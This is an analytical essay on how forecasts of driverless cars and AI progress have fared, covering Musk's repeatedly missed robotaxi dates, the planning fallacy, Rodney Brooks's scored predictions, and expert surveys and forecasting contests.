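In January 2026 Musk forecast that by December, if regulators agreed, fully autonomous Teslas would be running in "dozens of major cities" and across 25 to 50 per cent of the United States. In April he hoped to reach "a dozen or so states". Tesla's service runs in two, Texas and Florida. Together they have about a sixth of the country's people, and most of their residents live outside the service areas. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk named Las Vegas and Arizona as the next places for the Cybercab.

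Two older forecasts were also for 2026. In April 2025 Musk predicted "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" in the second half of 2026, which will be too high by a factor of several hundred or more. In July 2025 he said owners would "confidently" be able to add their cars to the fleet in 2026, and Elluswamy has now moved that date to 2027.

Musk guessed in April that customers would get unsupervised driving "probably in the fourth quarter", and he may be right for a handful of new buyers, though not for the people who already owned a Tesla. According to 刘, Tesla plans to sell a few Cybercabs for personal use in December, at $29,990 plus $299 a month for the driving software. His guess would be right for those buyers if the cars reach them this year and drive them around unsupervised.

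### What a missed date costs

Tesla investors sued in February 2023, alleging that Musk committed securities fraud by misleading them about when the cars would drive themselves. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", the legal term for optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

The ruling concerned whether investors could sue over the forecasts, not whether the forecasts were accurate or Musk believed them. Still, a court may treat such statements differently from how the public hears them. "Next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" has a number and a date, and it is one of the easiest forecasts in this history to check. American law also protects companies from liability for many forward-looking statements if they come with adequate warnings, so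 a chief executive who includes those warnings runs little legal risk by giving an early date.

An early date can be worth a lot of money. Tesla made a net profit of $787 million in the third quarter of 2026, and at the start of December its shares were worth about $1.68 trillion, more than 500 times its annual profit at that rate. Investors who pay that much must expect far larger profits from something Tesla doesn't yet do on a large scale, such as running robotaxis or selling humanoid robots. If half of the company's value depends on robotaxis and investors discount future profits by 10 per cent a year, a one-year delay would cut that half by 9 per cent, or about $76 billion, equal to about 24 years of profit at the current rate.

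Tesla also has a sales incentive to give early dates. It had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions at the end of September, and a driver who expects the software to work unsupervised within months has more reason to pay for it today. Recruitment probably adds to the pressure, though the evidence is circumstantial. Start-ups pay engineers partly in shares, which are worth little if the product is fifteen years away, and a talented engineer can choose between several companies that all say they are close.

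Honest companies are also at a disadvantage once listeners expect exaggeration. If investors assume that every company will take twice as long as it announces, they will interpret a truthful "four years" as eight. The company has to say "two years" for them to expect four, and anyone who takes that date literally will be misled.

Incentives can't explain everything, however. Musk gave much the same dates to audiences that weren't made up of investors, telling a TED audience in 2017 that drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. Investors have also kept Tesla's value high through more than a decade of missed dates, so they may not be paying much attention to the dates. And Musk's tone has changed even though the incentives are the same. He said in April 2026 that revenue from unsupervised driving would not be "super material this year", and Huang (2026), in *Tesla's driverless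 ambitions get regulatory reality check*, noticed a more cautious tone again in the summer.

### Planning from the inside

People also give early dates when they have nothing to gain from them. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late.

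In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The average forecast was 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible. The students took 56 days on average, and only about 30 per cent finished by the date they had thought most likely. The average time was around 1.6 times the average forecast, not far from the factor of two for driverless cars.

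In the same experiments, students who thought aloud while forecasting mostly described their plans and seldom mentioned how earlier projects had gone. When they did recall a delay, they tended to blame it on something unusual that wouldn't happen again. This would explain how a forecaster like Musk can miss his dates for thirteen years without becoming much more cautious, since each miss has its own cause and the next plan deals with it.

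Musk's explanations fit the pattern. In January 2026 he said Tesla needed 10 billion miles of data. In April, with that total close, he told investors that the current software was the last piece of the puzzle, then said it made no sense to deploy it widely before the "major architectural improvements" in version 15. On 3 December he blamed Hardware 3's problems on an apparent defect in another company's design inside the chip. IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) calculates that the defect left the computer with about 40 per cent of the advertised memory bandwidth (the speed at which it can move data). If Tesla learned of this only after selling the cars, its engineers could not have planned for this specific defect, but by taking the outside view they could have allowed for the likelihood of some such problem.

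But the planning fallacy is less well established for projects like this one. The students knew that a thesis could be finished, since thousands of people had done it. Nobody had built a driverless car for the public, so Musk had no close comparison in 2015. By 2020 he could use his own missed dates to judge how long the project was taking.

### The earliest of ten

The public may hear early dates even if forecasters as a group are unbiased. Suppose ten experts forecast when driverless taxis will open in a certain city. Their average is exactly right, and their forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, so about two-thirds fall within five years of the true date. A reporter who wants one quotation picks the earliest date.

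The smallest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. If forecasts have a standard deviation of five years and a reporter publishes the earliest of ten, the published date will be 7.7 years too early on average, even if every forecaster is honest and the group's average is correct. The gap grows with the number of forecasters the reporter can choose from.

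| Number of forecasters | Expected gap between the earliest date and the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| 10 | 7.7 years |
| 50 | 11.2 years |
| 100 | 12.5 years |

Real forecasters influence one another, which narrows the gap. If half of the variation in their forecasts comes from shared sources, such as the same conference talk, the gap for ten people falls to 5.4 years. Nobody forecasts a date that has already passed, so if the true wait is six years, the earliest forecast can't be 7.7 years too early. Reporters also sometimes quote sceptics. The example shows how large the effect could be, but its actual size would depend on how many forecasts each newsroom saw and left out.

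Some direct evidence suggests that news coverage made forecasts bolder. Headlines presented Urmson's goal for his son as a prediction, and left out the condition that RethinkX had attached to its forecast for 2030. Investors may also favour start-ups that promise earlier launch dates. Founders may be more optimistic than most to begin with, because people who think a technology is thirty years off rarely start a company to build it.

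Selection by the press helps explain why Musk became the best-known forecaster of driverless cars, but it doesn't explain his later misses well. If he had given the earliest date one year by chance, his later forecasts should have been no earlier than anyone else's. They stayed early, so the press must have picked someone who is consistently optimistic or has consistent reasons to sound optimistic.

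### Forecasters without a stake

If money were the main cause, people with nothing to sell should have made clearly better forecasts. The evidence from driverless cars is thin, because only four of the eight forecasts outsiders made before 2020 have reached their target dates. *Business Insider* and McKinsey were right, the British government missed its date, and Juniper Research's forecast was far too high. Even these outsiders had interests, since research firms sell reports and governments want to attract industry. Hinton had no radiology company to promote in 2016, though he worked part-time for Google, and his date for replacing radiologists was as bold as any carmaker's forecast.

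Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) analysed a larger set of forecasts, 95 in all, of when AI would reach human level. Some dated from the field's earliest decades. The experts disagreed widely with one another, and as a group their dates looked no different from those of non-experts such as writers and journalists. The experts' forecasts also looked much like older ones that had already failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

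Most of the forecasters Armstrong and Sotala studied had no product to launch, so people can keep forecasting the same wait year after year without a financial motive. Musk's forecasts show a similar pattern, with a wait of months instead of decades. But Armstrong and Sotala compared experts with non-experts and didn't test whether people who stood to gain made different forecasts. A vague event decades away is also easier to postpone than a taxi service in Austin. Their study describes opinion before 2012, and forecasts of 15 to 25 years made in 2012 point to 2027 to 2037, which has not yet arrived.

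In the thesis experiments, Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated how long they themselves would take, but did not make the same mistake about others. This favours asking an informed outsider over the person in charge, even when both are honest and neither is paid for the answer.

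## Forecasts that expected too little

Musk, the carmakers and Buehler's students all expected to finish earlier than they did. Other well-informed people expected the same technology to take longer than it did. Some were too pessimistic about when computers would recognise what was in a photograph, and others about when the public would be able to hail a driverless taxi.

### A photograph of a joke

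Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published *The state of Computer Vision and AI* on 22 October 2012, within weeks of the University of Toronto's ImageNet win. The essay is about a photograph of a man weighing himself in a corridor while Barack Obama, behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale and onlookers laugh. Karpathy (2012) explained that to get the joke, a viewer has to realise that some of the people are reflections in mirrors and that pressing on a scale raises the reading. The viewer also has to know that the man can't see the foot, that people are sensitive about their weight, and that the onlookers expect him to be confused.

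Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with that task. He believed "many crucial pieces" were missing, including the right training data, though some people thought that much more data and a clever learning algorithm would be enough. He suspected that a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world.

The essay's full title ends "we are really, really far away" but gives no date, so we can't measure how many years off the forecast was. In March 2023, a little over ten years after the essay, OpenAI showed GPT-4 explaining why a photograph of a phone with a bulky monitor plug in its charging socket was funny. Readers can disagree about whether ten years is "really, really far", but Karpathy's guess about the method is easier to judge. GPT-4 had no body and learned from a vast amount of text and pictures, which is close to the approach he doubted. Much of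 what a model needs to know about scales and embarrassment was in the text. He was right, though, that the training data would be a large part of the problem.

The Obama photograph is no longer a good test because a model may have learned the explanation from Karpathy's essay. A fluent description also doesn't prove that a model has worked out where things are in a room. For that reason, *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2026) tests general models separately on tasks such as judging depth and the angles of surfaces, and compares them with specialist programs.

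Computers learned to name objects long before they learned to explain jokes. In the 2014 ImageNet contest, the best program had an error rate of 6.7 per cent, down from about 15 per cent two years earlier. Karpathy, the better of two people who took the same test, got 5.1 per cent wrong, according to a9t9 (2014), a text-recognition website. About two-thirds of his mistakes came from difficulty learning the 1,000 categories, many of which were breeds of dog. Programs beat his score early in 2015.

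### Five years to recognise a bird

On 24 September 2014, Randall Munroe's webcomic xkcd showed a programmer being asked for an app that checks whether a photo was taken in a national park. She says she needs a few hours. When asked to make the app also check whether the photo shows a bird, she says she needs "a research team and five years". If read as a forecast, this meant that the bird check would be ready in September 2019.

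The photo-sharing site Flickr replied to the comic within four weeks, as PetaPixel's *Flickr Responds to XKCD Challenge* (2014) reported. Users could drag a photo onto a web page to find out whether it showed a park, a bird, both or neither. The page used the location stored with the photo to check for a park. To check for a bird, a neural network turned the picture into a short list of numbers, and more than 1,000 small programs each checked those numbers for one kind of object or scene. Flickr had spent about a year on the system and was already using it to improve its photo search, so the programmer's estimate was about five years too long when the comic appeared.

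Munroe was joking about how hard it is for outsiders to tell an easy task from a difficult one, and the estimate was reasonable for a team starting from nothing. But by the time Flickr replied in 2014, nobody had to start from nothing, because researchers had published the ImageNet photo collection in 2009. Still, given the field's slow progress since the 1960s, five years could easily have seemed too short. The comic's caption recalls that in that decade Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave some students a summer to make a computer identify objects through a camera.

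### Why consumer recognition spread quickly

In 2013 Google began letting people search their own unlabelled photos for things such as flowers, and its photo service passed a billion users in 2019. Facebook had even more reason to recognise images automatically, because its users were uploading 400 million a day. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that the company wanted to choose which photos to show people and to remove offensive ones before anyone saw them. In 2016 Facebook started describing photos automatically to blind users.

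Face recognition spread just as fast. In 2014 Facebook's researchers had a program that could tell whether two photos showed the same person about as reliably as people can. In November 2017 Apple began selling a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face. About half of American smartphones are iPhones, and nearly all new iPhones since then have had the feature, so face unlocking probably passed the one-tenth threshold for wide use within a few years. British airports began trials in 2008 of gates that compare a traveller's face with the passport photo, and in October 2025 the European Union began recording the faces of foreign visitors at its external borders.

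Mistakes do little harm in most of these uses. Someone who searches for birds and gets a picture of a kite scrolls past it, and someone whose phone fails to recognise them enters a passcode. A program that mislabels one photo in 15 has barely reached the first of Karpathy's nines, yet it is good enough for searching holiday pictures. The same kind of software is much less acceptable where mistakes can do serious harm. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after a face-recognition program wrongly matched him to a shoplifter.

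The companies could also send the software to machines that people already owned. Extra copies of a program cost nothing to make if the machines exist, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He argues that software still typically takes 20 years or more to spread, because businesses are slow to change how they work. Photo search spread much faster, probably because Google and Flickr improved an existing search box, so users didn't have to change anything. Apple's face unlocking needed a special sensor, but people were going to replace their phones anyway.

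Companies could sell photo search without a licence. At first they could do the same with face recognition, but some uses of it later faced legal challenges. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law, and in November 2021 it said it would close its face-recognition system and delete the face data of more than a billion people. Radiology software uses similar neural networks, but it needs a licence, and its mistakes can kill patients.

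### Brooks's dated forecasts

Brooks spent decades at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *My Dated Predictions*, published on 1 January 2018, Brooks (2018) observed that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after a demonstration. He made dated forecasts about cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050.

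Brooks used three kinds of forecast. "No earlier than 2032" means the event will not happen before 2032, "by 2031" means it will have happened by then, and "not in my lifetime" means it will not happen before 2050. Some forecasts combine the first two into a window. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) colours a date green if it was accurate, red if he was too pessimistic and a shade of blue if he was too optimistic.

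The table scores Brooks's main driving forecasts under two definitions of a driverless taxi. The plain definition requires only that the taxi have no human driver on board. Brooks's own definition also requires it to operate without remote human help.

| What Brooks forecast for the US | No earlier than | Plain reading | Brooks's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Under three months too late if the Phoenix suburbs count; otherwise right | Right |
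| Taxis in 10 major cities | 2025 | Right: Waymo reached 10 urban areas by March 2026 | Right |
| Taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Almost certainly right | Right, even if remote help is allowed |
| A taxi service in a major city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | Wrong by about 7½ years in San Francisco, or 11 in the Phoenix suburbs | Not yet due |
| A city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027, and by 2031 | Right on the early date, barring a surprise this month; the late one is open | The same |
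| Taxis on every street of Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet due | Not yet due |

The two readings differ most over the forecast for 2032. Brooks specified a service that takes passengers from anywhere to anywhere, "even in a restricted geographical area", and noted that Uber and ordinary taxis could already do this. Waymo dropped its waiting list in San Francisco in the summer of 2024, eight years before Brooks's date, and then let anyone there order a driverless car. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes his comment from a year earlier that Waymo's service "looks and feels like this", but he still didn't mark the forecast as wrong.

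### Is a car with remote help driverless?

Brooks mainly argues that companies had promised cars that would drive themselves, but people help Waymo's cars in at least three ways. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff guide a car when its software can't handle a situation, for instance by telling it to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Freelancers, whom Waymo finds through an app called Honk, shut doors that passengers have left open. Brooks also complains that Waymo chooses his pickup spot and rarely drops him at his own door.

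Many readers think Brooks changed the terms once Waymo had succeeded. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the pseudonymous writer gwern called Brooks's criticisms of Waymo "absurd to the point of dishonesty". Another commenter suspected that Brooks would accept a car as driverless only if Waymo cut its internet connection. Others defended him, arguing that a car isn't driving itself if people operate it. A year later, in calvinfo's thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard* on the same forum, one reader accused Brooks of "rules lawyering". Another replied that Brooks had always meant Level 5, but withdrew the point after seeing that he had written of Level 4.

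His earlier updates partly clear him. In January 2019, almost two years before Waymo's driverless service opened to the public, Brooks wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". This rules out remote driving but does not clearly rule out remote assistance, in which the car still drives itself. By January 2022 he required "no one in the loop at a company office", which rules out remote assistance too. The original forecast mentions neither remote driving nor remote assistance. Brooks tightened his wording before the San Francisco service existed, but after the one near Phoenix opened.

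His claim that cars with remote help fall short of Level 4 is weaker, because SAE International's definitions allow remote assistance at that level. He also wrote in January 2026 that the cars were believed to need help every few miles, but in California that summer they stopped for help about once every 206 miles.

Brooks has a stronger case about cost and dependence. Much of the appeal of a driverless taxi is that nobody has to pay a driver, and every remote worker reduces that saving. One Hacker News commenter replied that factory automation paid off when one operator could run eight machines instead of one, so a robotaxi company can save money without removing people altogether.

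The cars' dependence on human help is harder to dismiss, because many may need it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request human confirmation. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, and that the surge in requests created a backlog. Stationary cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. It then changed the software so that the cars would act more decisively in a power cut.

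On balance, it is better to read the 2032 forecast plainly. Passengers could travel freely around a large part of San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, which is what most readers in 2018 would have thought Brooks doubted. His evidence about remote help is more relevant to whether robotaxis will make money than to whether they exist.

### A partial concession

On 26 July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) declared early that his forecast about 50 cities had been right. He admitted that he had originally meant "really driverless" taxis, but said he would now count services with remote help because the world had changed. He would still not count cars with a safety driver in either front seat.

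The concession did not make Brooks's forecast wrong. He expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and could not see it growing fivefold, to 50, in 2027. It was in 15 by November, so he had again expected slightly too little, but it would still have to add 35 in about 13 months to prove him wrong. If he applied the same rule to the forecast for 2032, he would have to mark it as far too pessimistic, but in July he left it open.

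### Why "no earlier than" is easier to satisfy

A forecast of "no earlier than 2032" comes true if the event happens in 2032 or later, or never happens, whereas a forecast of a single year can be too early or too late.

If an event is equally likely to happen in any of the 20 years from 2022 to 2041, a forecast of "no earlier than 2025" has an 85 per cent chance of being right. "Between 2025 and 2029" has a 25 per cent chance, and "in 2025" has only 5 per cent. A forecaster who chooses early enough dates can get nearly every "no earlier than" forecast right while saying almost nothing about when the events will happen.

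A simple count of successes therefore overstates how well this kind of forecaster did. By January 2023 Brooks had marked 14 forecasts across all his subjects as accurate and only one as too pessimistic. In 2018 he had predicted motorway lanes reserved for driverless cars no earlier than 2021, and garages where cars park themselves no earlier than 2023. Neither appeared before those dates, but only because almost nobody was trying to build them, and in 2022 he questioned whether he deserved credit.

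A "no earlier than" forecast is more impressive if other experts expected the event sooner and if it happened soon after the date. Brooks's forecast about ten cities meets both conditions. When he made it, GM was planning to launch in several dense cities in 2019, and Waymo reached its tenth urban area about 14 months after Brooks's earliest date. Brooks also keeps a list of 20 forecasts by car and technology executives, which he collected in 2017. By his reading, none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true. Most of his own wrong forecasts have also been too optimistic, which makes the forecast for 2032 an exception.

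### The gloom of 2019 to 2023

Brooks was cautious when most of the industry was optimistic, while many others became pessimistic only after the early deadlines had passed. Ford's chief executive admitted in 2019 that the company had overestimated how soon driverless cars would arrive, and Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving units over the next two years.

Pessimism about self-driving cars probably peaked in October 2022. On the 10th, Bloomberg Businessweek published *Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere* (Chafkin, 2022). Its introduction says that $100 billion of investment had "mostly taken us in circles" and cites an emerging consensus of experts. Eight days later, Fortune published a similar verdict in *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022).

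Then Argo AI closed. Doug Field, who led technology development at Ford, said that building a robotaxi for a dense city was "harder than putting a man on the moon" (Raymunt, 2022). Ford moved its money to driver assistance. Axios' *The automaker path to autonomous cars has changed* (2022) reported that shares in Aurora and TuSimple, another truck company, had plunged, and that investors valued Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, at $17 billion instead of the expected $50 billion.

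Some commentators went further. In *It's time to admit self-driving cars aren't going to happen*, Etherington (2022) explained below the headline that he meant not in our lifetimes and not on an "omnipresent scale". That claim is much weaker than the headline and is still open.

A few people disagreed at the time. Crowe (2022), in *No, autonomous vehicles aren't dead*, objected that "hot-take artists" had written off every company because one had failed. The day before Argo's closure became public, Kyle Vogt of Cruise told GM's investors that the companies with the best product had "pulled ahead and are accelerating". This described Waymo well, but Cruise halted its driverless cars a year later.

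Pessimism returned after Cruise collapsed. California had suspended only Cruise, and Waymo's cars were still carrying passengers in San Francisco. Yet in January 2024 the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described sceptics as "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. Waymo's ridership grew faster that summer than at any time since.

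The pessimists inferred too much about the whole technology from the failure of individual companies. Suppose ten companies are trying to build a robotaxi and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. If five of them give up, it is still 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The failures would matter more if they had a common cause that also affected the survivors, such as a flaw in everyone's sensors. But Ford left because it wanted quicker returns, whereas Waymo's parent company could afford to wait.

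The pessimists have a better record on profit and scale. In January 2023 Brooks called robotaxis "decades away from profitability", according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*, and Waymo is still losing money. Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, a Canadian report for transport planners, predicts that driverless cars will become common and affordable "probably in the 2040s to 2060s". It suggests that affluent people who can't drive may start to benefit in the 2030s, but that was too late, because some were already riding alone in Waymo's cars in the 2020s. The later dates are still plausible. At Waymo's latest pace in California, robotaxis would not reach a tenth of American driving until about 2044.

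## Surveys, forecasting contests and analysts' projections

Most of the forecasts described so far came from individuals, and reporters had a reason to quote the boldest. Surveys avoid this problem by counting everyone who answers. Averaging also cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. In the 2010s, most people who followed driverless cars were reading the same company announcements. On the limited evidence available, groups have done somewhat better than famous individuals, mainly because they changed their minds sooner.

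### A contest with deadlines

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School ran the best early test with Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasting contests. Between July 2017 and August 2018, nearly 1,600 people made almost 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions about electric and driverless cars, eight of which concerned driverless cars. Participants could change their probabilities until a question closed. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde tracked how the crowd's combined probabilities changed in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*.

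| Question | Crowd's early odds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will Uber settle or lose Waymo's trade-secrets case by July 2018? | About 75% yes | Yes |
| Will a US law exempt more driverless cars from safety standards by January 2018? | About 30% yes | No |
| How many developers will have copied Baidu's driving software by 30 March 2018? | Split between three ranges | 2,001 to 3,000, the highest of the three |
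| Will Waymo open a driverless service to the public by July 2018? | About 75% yes, later 15% | Yes, under the contest's rules |
| Will GM test a self-driving car in New York City by April 2018? | About 70% yes | No |
| How many accident reports will California receive in the first half of 2018? | Up to 90% for fewer than 10 | 26 |
| Will Audi sell or lease a car with its Level 3 system by 20 July 2018? | Near 0% yes | No |
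| How many companies will hold California permits for driverless tests on 1 July 2018? | About 70% for one to three | None |

Six of these questions can be treated as yes-or-no questions, if the one about permits is reduced to whether anyone would have one. Based on the early odds, the crowd's average Brier score on those six was about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent. Six questions are too few to prove much, but Kapoor and colleagues found that the crowd was generally optimistic during the first half of six of the eight questions. Soon after GM's subsidiary Cruise announced plans to test in New York, the crowd gave GM a 70 per cent chance of doing so, so it seems to have trusted company plans about as much as reporters did.

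The crowd then changed its mind, which company leaders seldom did in public. Its odds on GM halved in January 2018 and fell almost to zero by April, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Across all 17 questions, the crowd favoured the right answer from the start in five and switched to it later in ten. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that it had performed "quite well". That is a fair description of the final odds, but somebody planning a year ahead would have had only the early ones.

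Under the organisers' official ruling, the crowd was wrong on the Waymo question to the end. The organisers counted rides for invited members of Waymo's Early Rider programme, and they allowed an employee on board as long as nobody sat in the driver's seat. The sceptics were right on the ordinary meaning of the question, because Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020. By early 2018 almost every forecaster was at least 80 per cent sure of one answer or the other, so the crowd's 15 per cent was an average of two confident groups that may have read the question differently.

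Some forecasters were clearly better than others. Three of the top ten had also finished in the top ten of a similar contest in 2016. Only 143 people entered both, so luck alone would hardly ever produce that overlap.

### Surveys with distant dates

Surveys of experts have mostly asked about dates too far off to check. In September 2012 IEEE, a professional body for engineers, announced that driverless cars would account for "up to 75 percent" of cars on the road by 2040. IEEE attributed the figure to "distinguished members" in the announcement, which The Auto Channel reprinted in *Look Ma, No Hands! Driverless Vehicles* (2012).

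If the forecast is read as predicting 75 per cent, it is nearly impossible to meet in the United States. The country has roughly 300 million vehicles, and about 16 million new ones are sold there each year. If every vehicle sold from January 2027 were driverless and stayed in use, the share would reach 75 per cent only at the end of 2040.

In a broader survey in 2014, IEEE questioned more than 200 people in the field, including researchers, officials and university students. Autocar Pro (2014) reported the survey's main finding as a forecast that mass-produced cars would have no steering wheels, pedals, horns or rear-view mirrors by 2035. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, but nearly every other new car still has both.

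In early 2018 the transport consultancy Fehr & Peers ran a Delphi panel, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. This stops the most senior or talkative person from dominating. The 27 panellists came from universities, public agencies, technology firms and the consultancy itself. According to *What do Leading Transportation Experts Say About AV Travel in 2050?*, they expected driverless vehicles to make up more of the 2050 fleet than did other studies, which averaged about 60 per cent.

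Hopkins and Schwanen asked a Delphi panel of British experts how soon 15 per cent of new vehicles would have Level 3 automation or higher, and found considerable disagreement. They had trouble recruiting participants and described their results as exploratory.

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their median forecast for when machines would outperform people at driving a truck was 2027. Grace's team had told them to consider what would be feasible, not how fast companies would adopt it.

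That forecast could prove to be one of the more accurate in this history. Driverless trucks now haul freight on Texas motorways, though they still cost far more per mile than trucks with drivers. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) projects that they will compete on cost in the United States in 2028. If that is right, and if motorway driving counts as driving a truck, the researchers' forecast, made eleven years ahead, will have been about a year too early. Driverless trucks would take longer to handle loading bays, city streets and snow.

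### How industry leaders moved their dates

The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed industry leaders about driverless vehicles several times, which shows how the dates predicted by similar respondents have changed. *Where to next?* compares the third survey with the one from 2023. It mentions more than 450,000 American robotaxi rides a week, a level Waymo reached around the end of 2025, so the two surveys were roughly two years apart.

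| Milestone | Date given in 2023 | Date given in the third survey |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis on a large scale worldwide | 2029 | 2030 |
| Fully autonomous trucking viable | 2031 | 2032 |
| City pilots of private cars at Level 4 | 2030 | 2032 |

The robotaxi and truck dates slipped by about half a year for every year that passed. If the robotaxi date keeps slipping at that rate, a four-year wait will become eight years. The date for private cars slipped a full year each year, so it was as far away in the second survey as in the first. Elon Musk's date for an unsupervised Tesla slipped by about 0.8 years per year between 2015 and 2026, faster than the industry leaders' dates for robotaxis and trucks but slower than their date for private cars. The industry leaders' trend is based on only two surveys, and some of the change may come from different people answering.

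The respondents also came to expect less automation in private cars. In 2023, 52 per cent thought the mass market would centre on Level 3 or higher by 2035. In the third survey 39 per cent did, and 49 per cent expected an improved form of Level 2. They named cost as the biggest problem, ahead of liability and technology, and raised their estimates of the cost of developing driverless trucks by 50 to 60 per cent.

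Future Agenda's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) quotes a projection by McKinsey's analysts that up to 15 per cent of new vehicles sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous. Industry leaders now expect autonomous private cars to be at the pilot stage in 2032.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey designed to avoid many of these weaknesses. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, as do 60 "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests.

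*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that answers a series of surveys, each with five or six questions. Most questions have written rules for settling the answer. When forecasting a quantity, panellists give a median, a value they think the result has a 25 per cent chance of falling below, and a value they think it has a 25 per cent chance of exceeding. They also explain their reasoning and can win prizes for accuracy. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

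The participants were not typical of those invited. For instance, 28 per cent had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI, compared with 14 per cent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this and found no meaningful change in the results.

The first survey asked what percentage of American ride-hailing trips would be in vehicles at Level 4 or above in 2027 and in 2030. The organisers told panellists that the share was 0.27 per cent in late 2024. The last two columns below show how often driverless rides would have to double to reach each 2030 median by the end of that year, if the total number of rides stays the same.

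| Group | Median for 2027 | Median for 2030 | Doubling time needed from April 2025 | Doubling time needed from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% | 20% | 11 months | About 10 months |
| Public | 5% | 12% | 12 months | About 12 months |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% | 14 months | 13 to 14 months |

The experts' forecast of a rise from 0.27 to 20 per cent requires a 74-fold increase, or about 6.2 doublings. Over the 72 months from the end of 2024 to the end of 2030, that is one doubling every 11.6 months. But the organisers calculated the 0.27 per cent figure for late 2024 from the 250,000 weekly rides that Waymo reported in April 2025. Counting from April leaves 68 months, or one doubling every 11 months.

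Waymo kept to that pace until March 2026 and has grown much more slowly since. In September it provided an estimated 500,000 to 630,000 rides a week, or 0.5 to 0.7 per cent of the organisers' total of 13.6 million rides a day. If Waymo's rides double every 11 months again, its share will be 13 to 17 per cent at the end of 2030. If they double every 20.5 months, the latest pace in California, it will be 3 to 4 per cent, well below all three medians.

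The organisers' total may be too high. Lyft's figures suggest about 9 million rides a day, which would put Waymo's share at up to 1 per cent already. The share would then have to double every 11 to 12 months from now on to meet the experts' forecast.

The median forecasts for 2027 will be harder to reach. Using the organisers' total, driverless rides would have to double about every four months until the end of 2027 to reach the experts' 7 per cent. Even reaching the superforecasters' 2 per cent would take faster growth than Waymo has managed since early 2025.

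Tesla could still make the experts' forecast for 2030 come true. Twenty per cent of 13.6 million daily rides is 2.7 million, which a fleet of about 113,000 cars could provide if each gave 24 rides a day, as Waymo's do. Tesla's Texas factory can reportedly build more cars than that in a year. The forecast therefore depends less on production than on whether Tesla's software can drive the cars unsupervised and whether enough people want the rides.

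One panellist worked from Waymo's fleet instead. Waymo had 1,500 cars and planned to have 3,500 by the end of 2026. If the fleet kept growing 2.3-fold a year, it would reach about 8,200 cars at the end of 2027, enough for 1.4 per cent of rides, and 104,000 at the end of 2030, enough for 18 per cent. The panellist raised these figures to allow for Tesla. Waymo passed its 2026 target early, with at least 3,800 cars by September. But even under this optimistic calculation, Waymo's share of rides in 2027 would be only a fifth of what the median expert expected for driverless cars.

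Other panellists pointed to past missed dates. One wrote, "At every point in the past this has seemed much closer than in actuality." Another thought that Waymo had to tailor its system to each city, down to individual junctions, so its growth would be closer to linear than exponential. Waymo's quick opening in Tampa counts against that argument, though its slower growth in rides since March 2026 fits the prediction.

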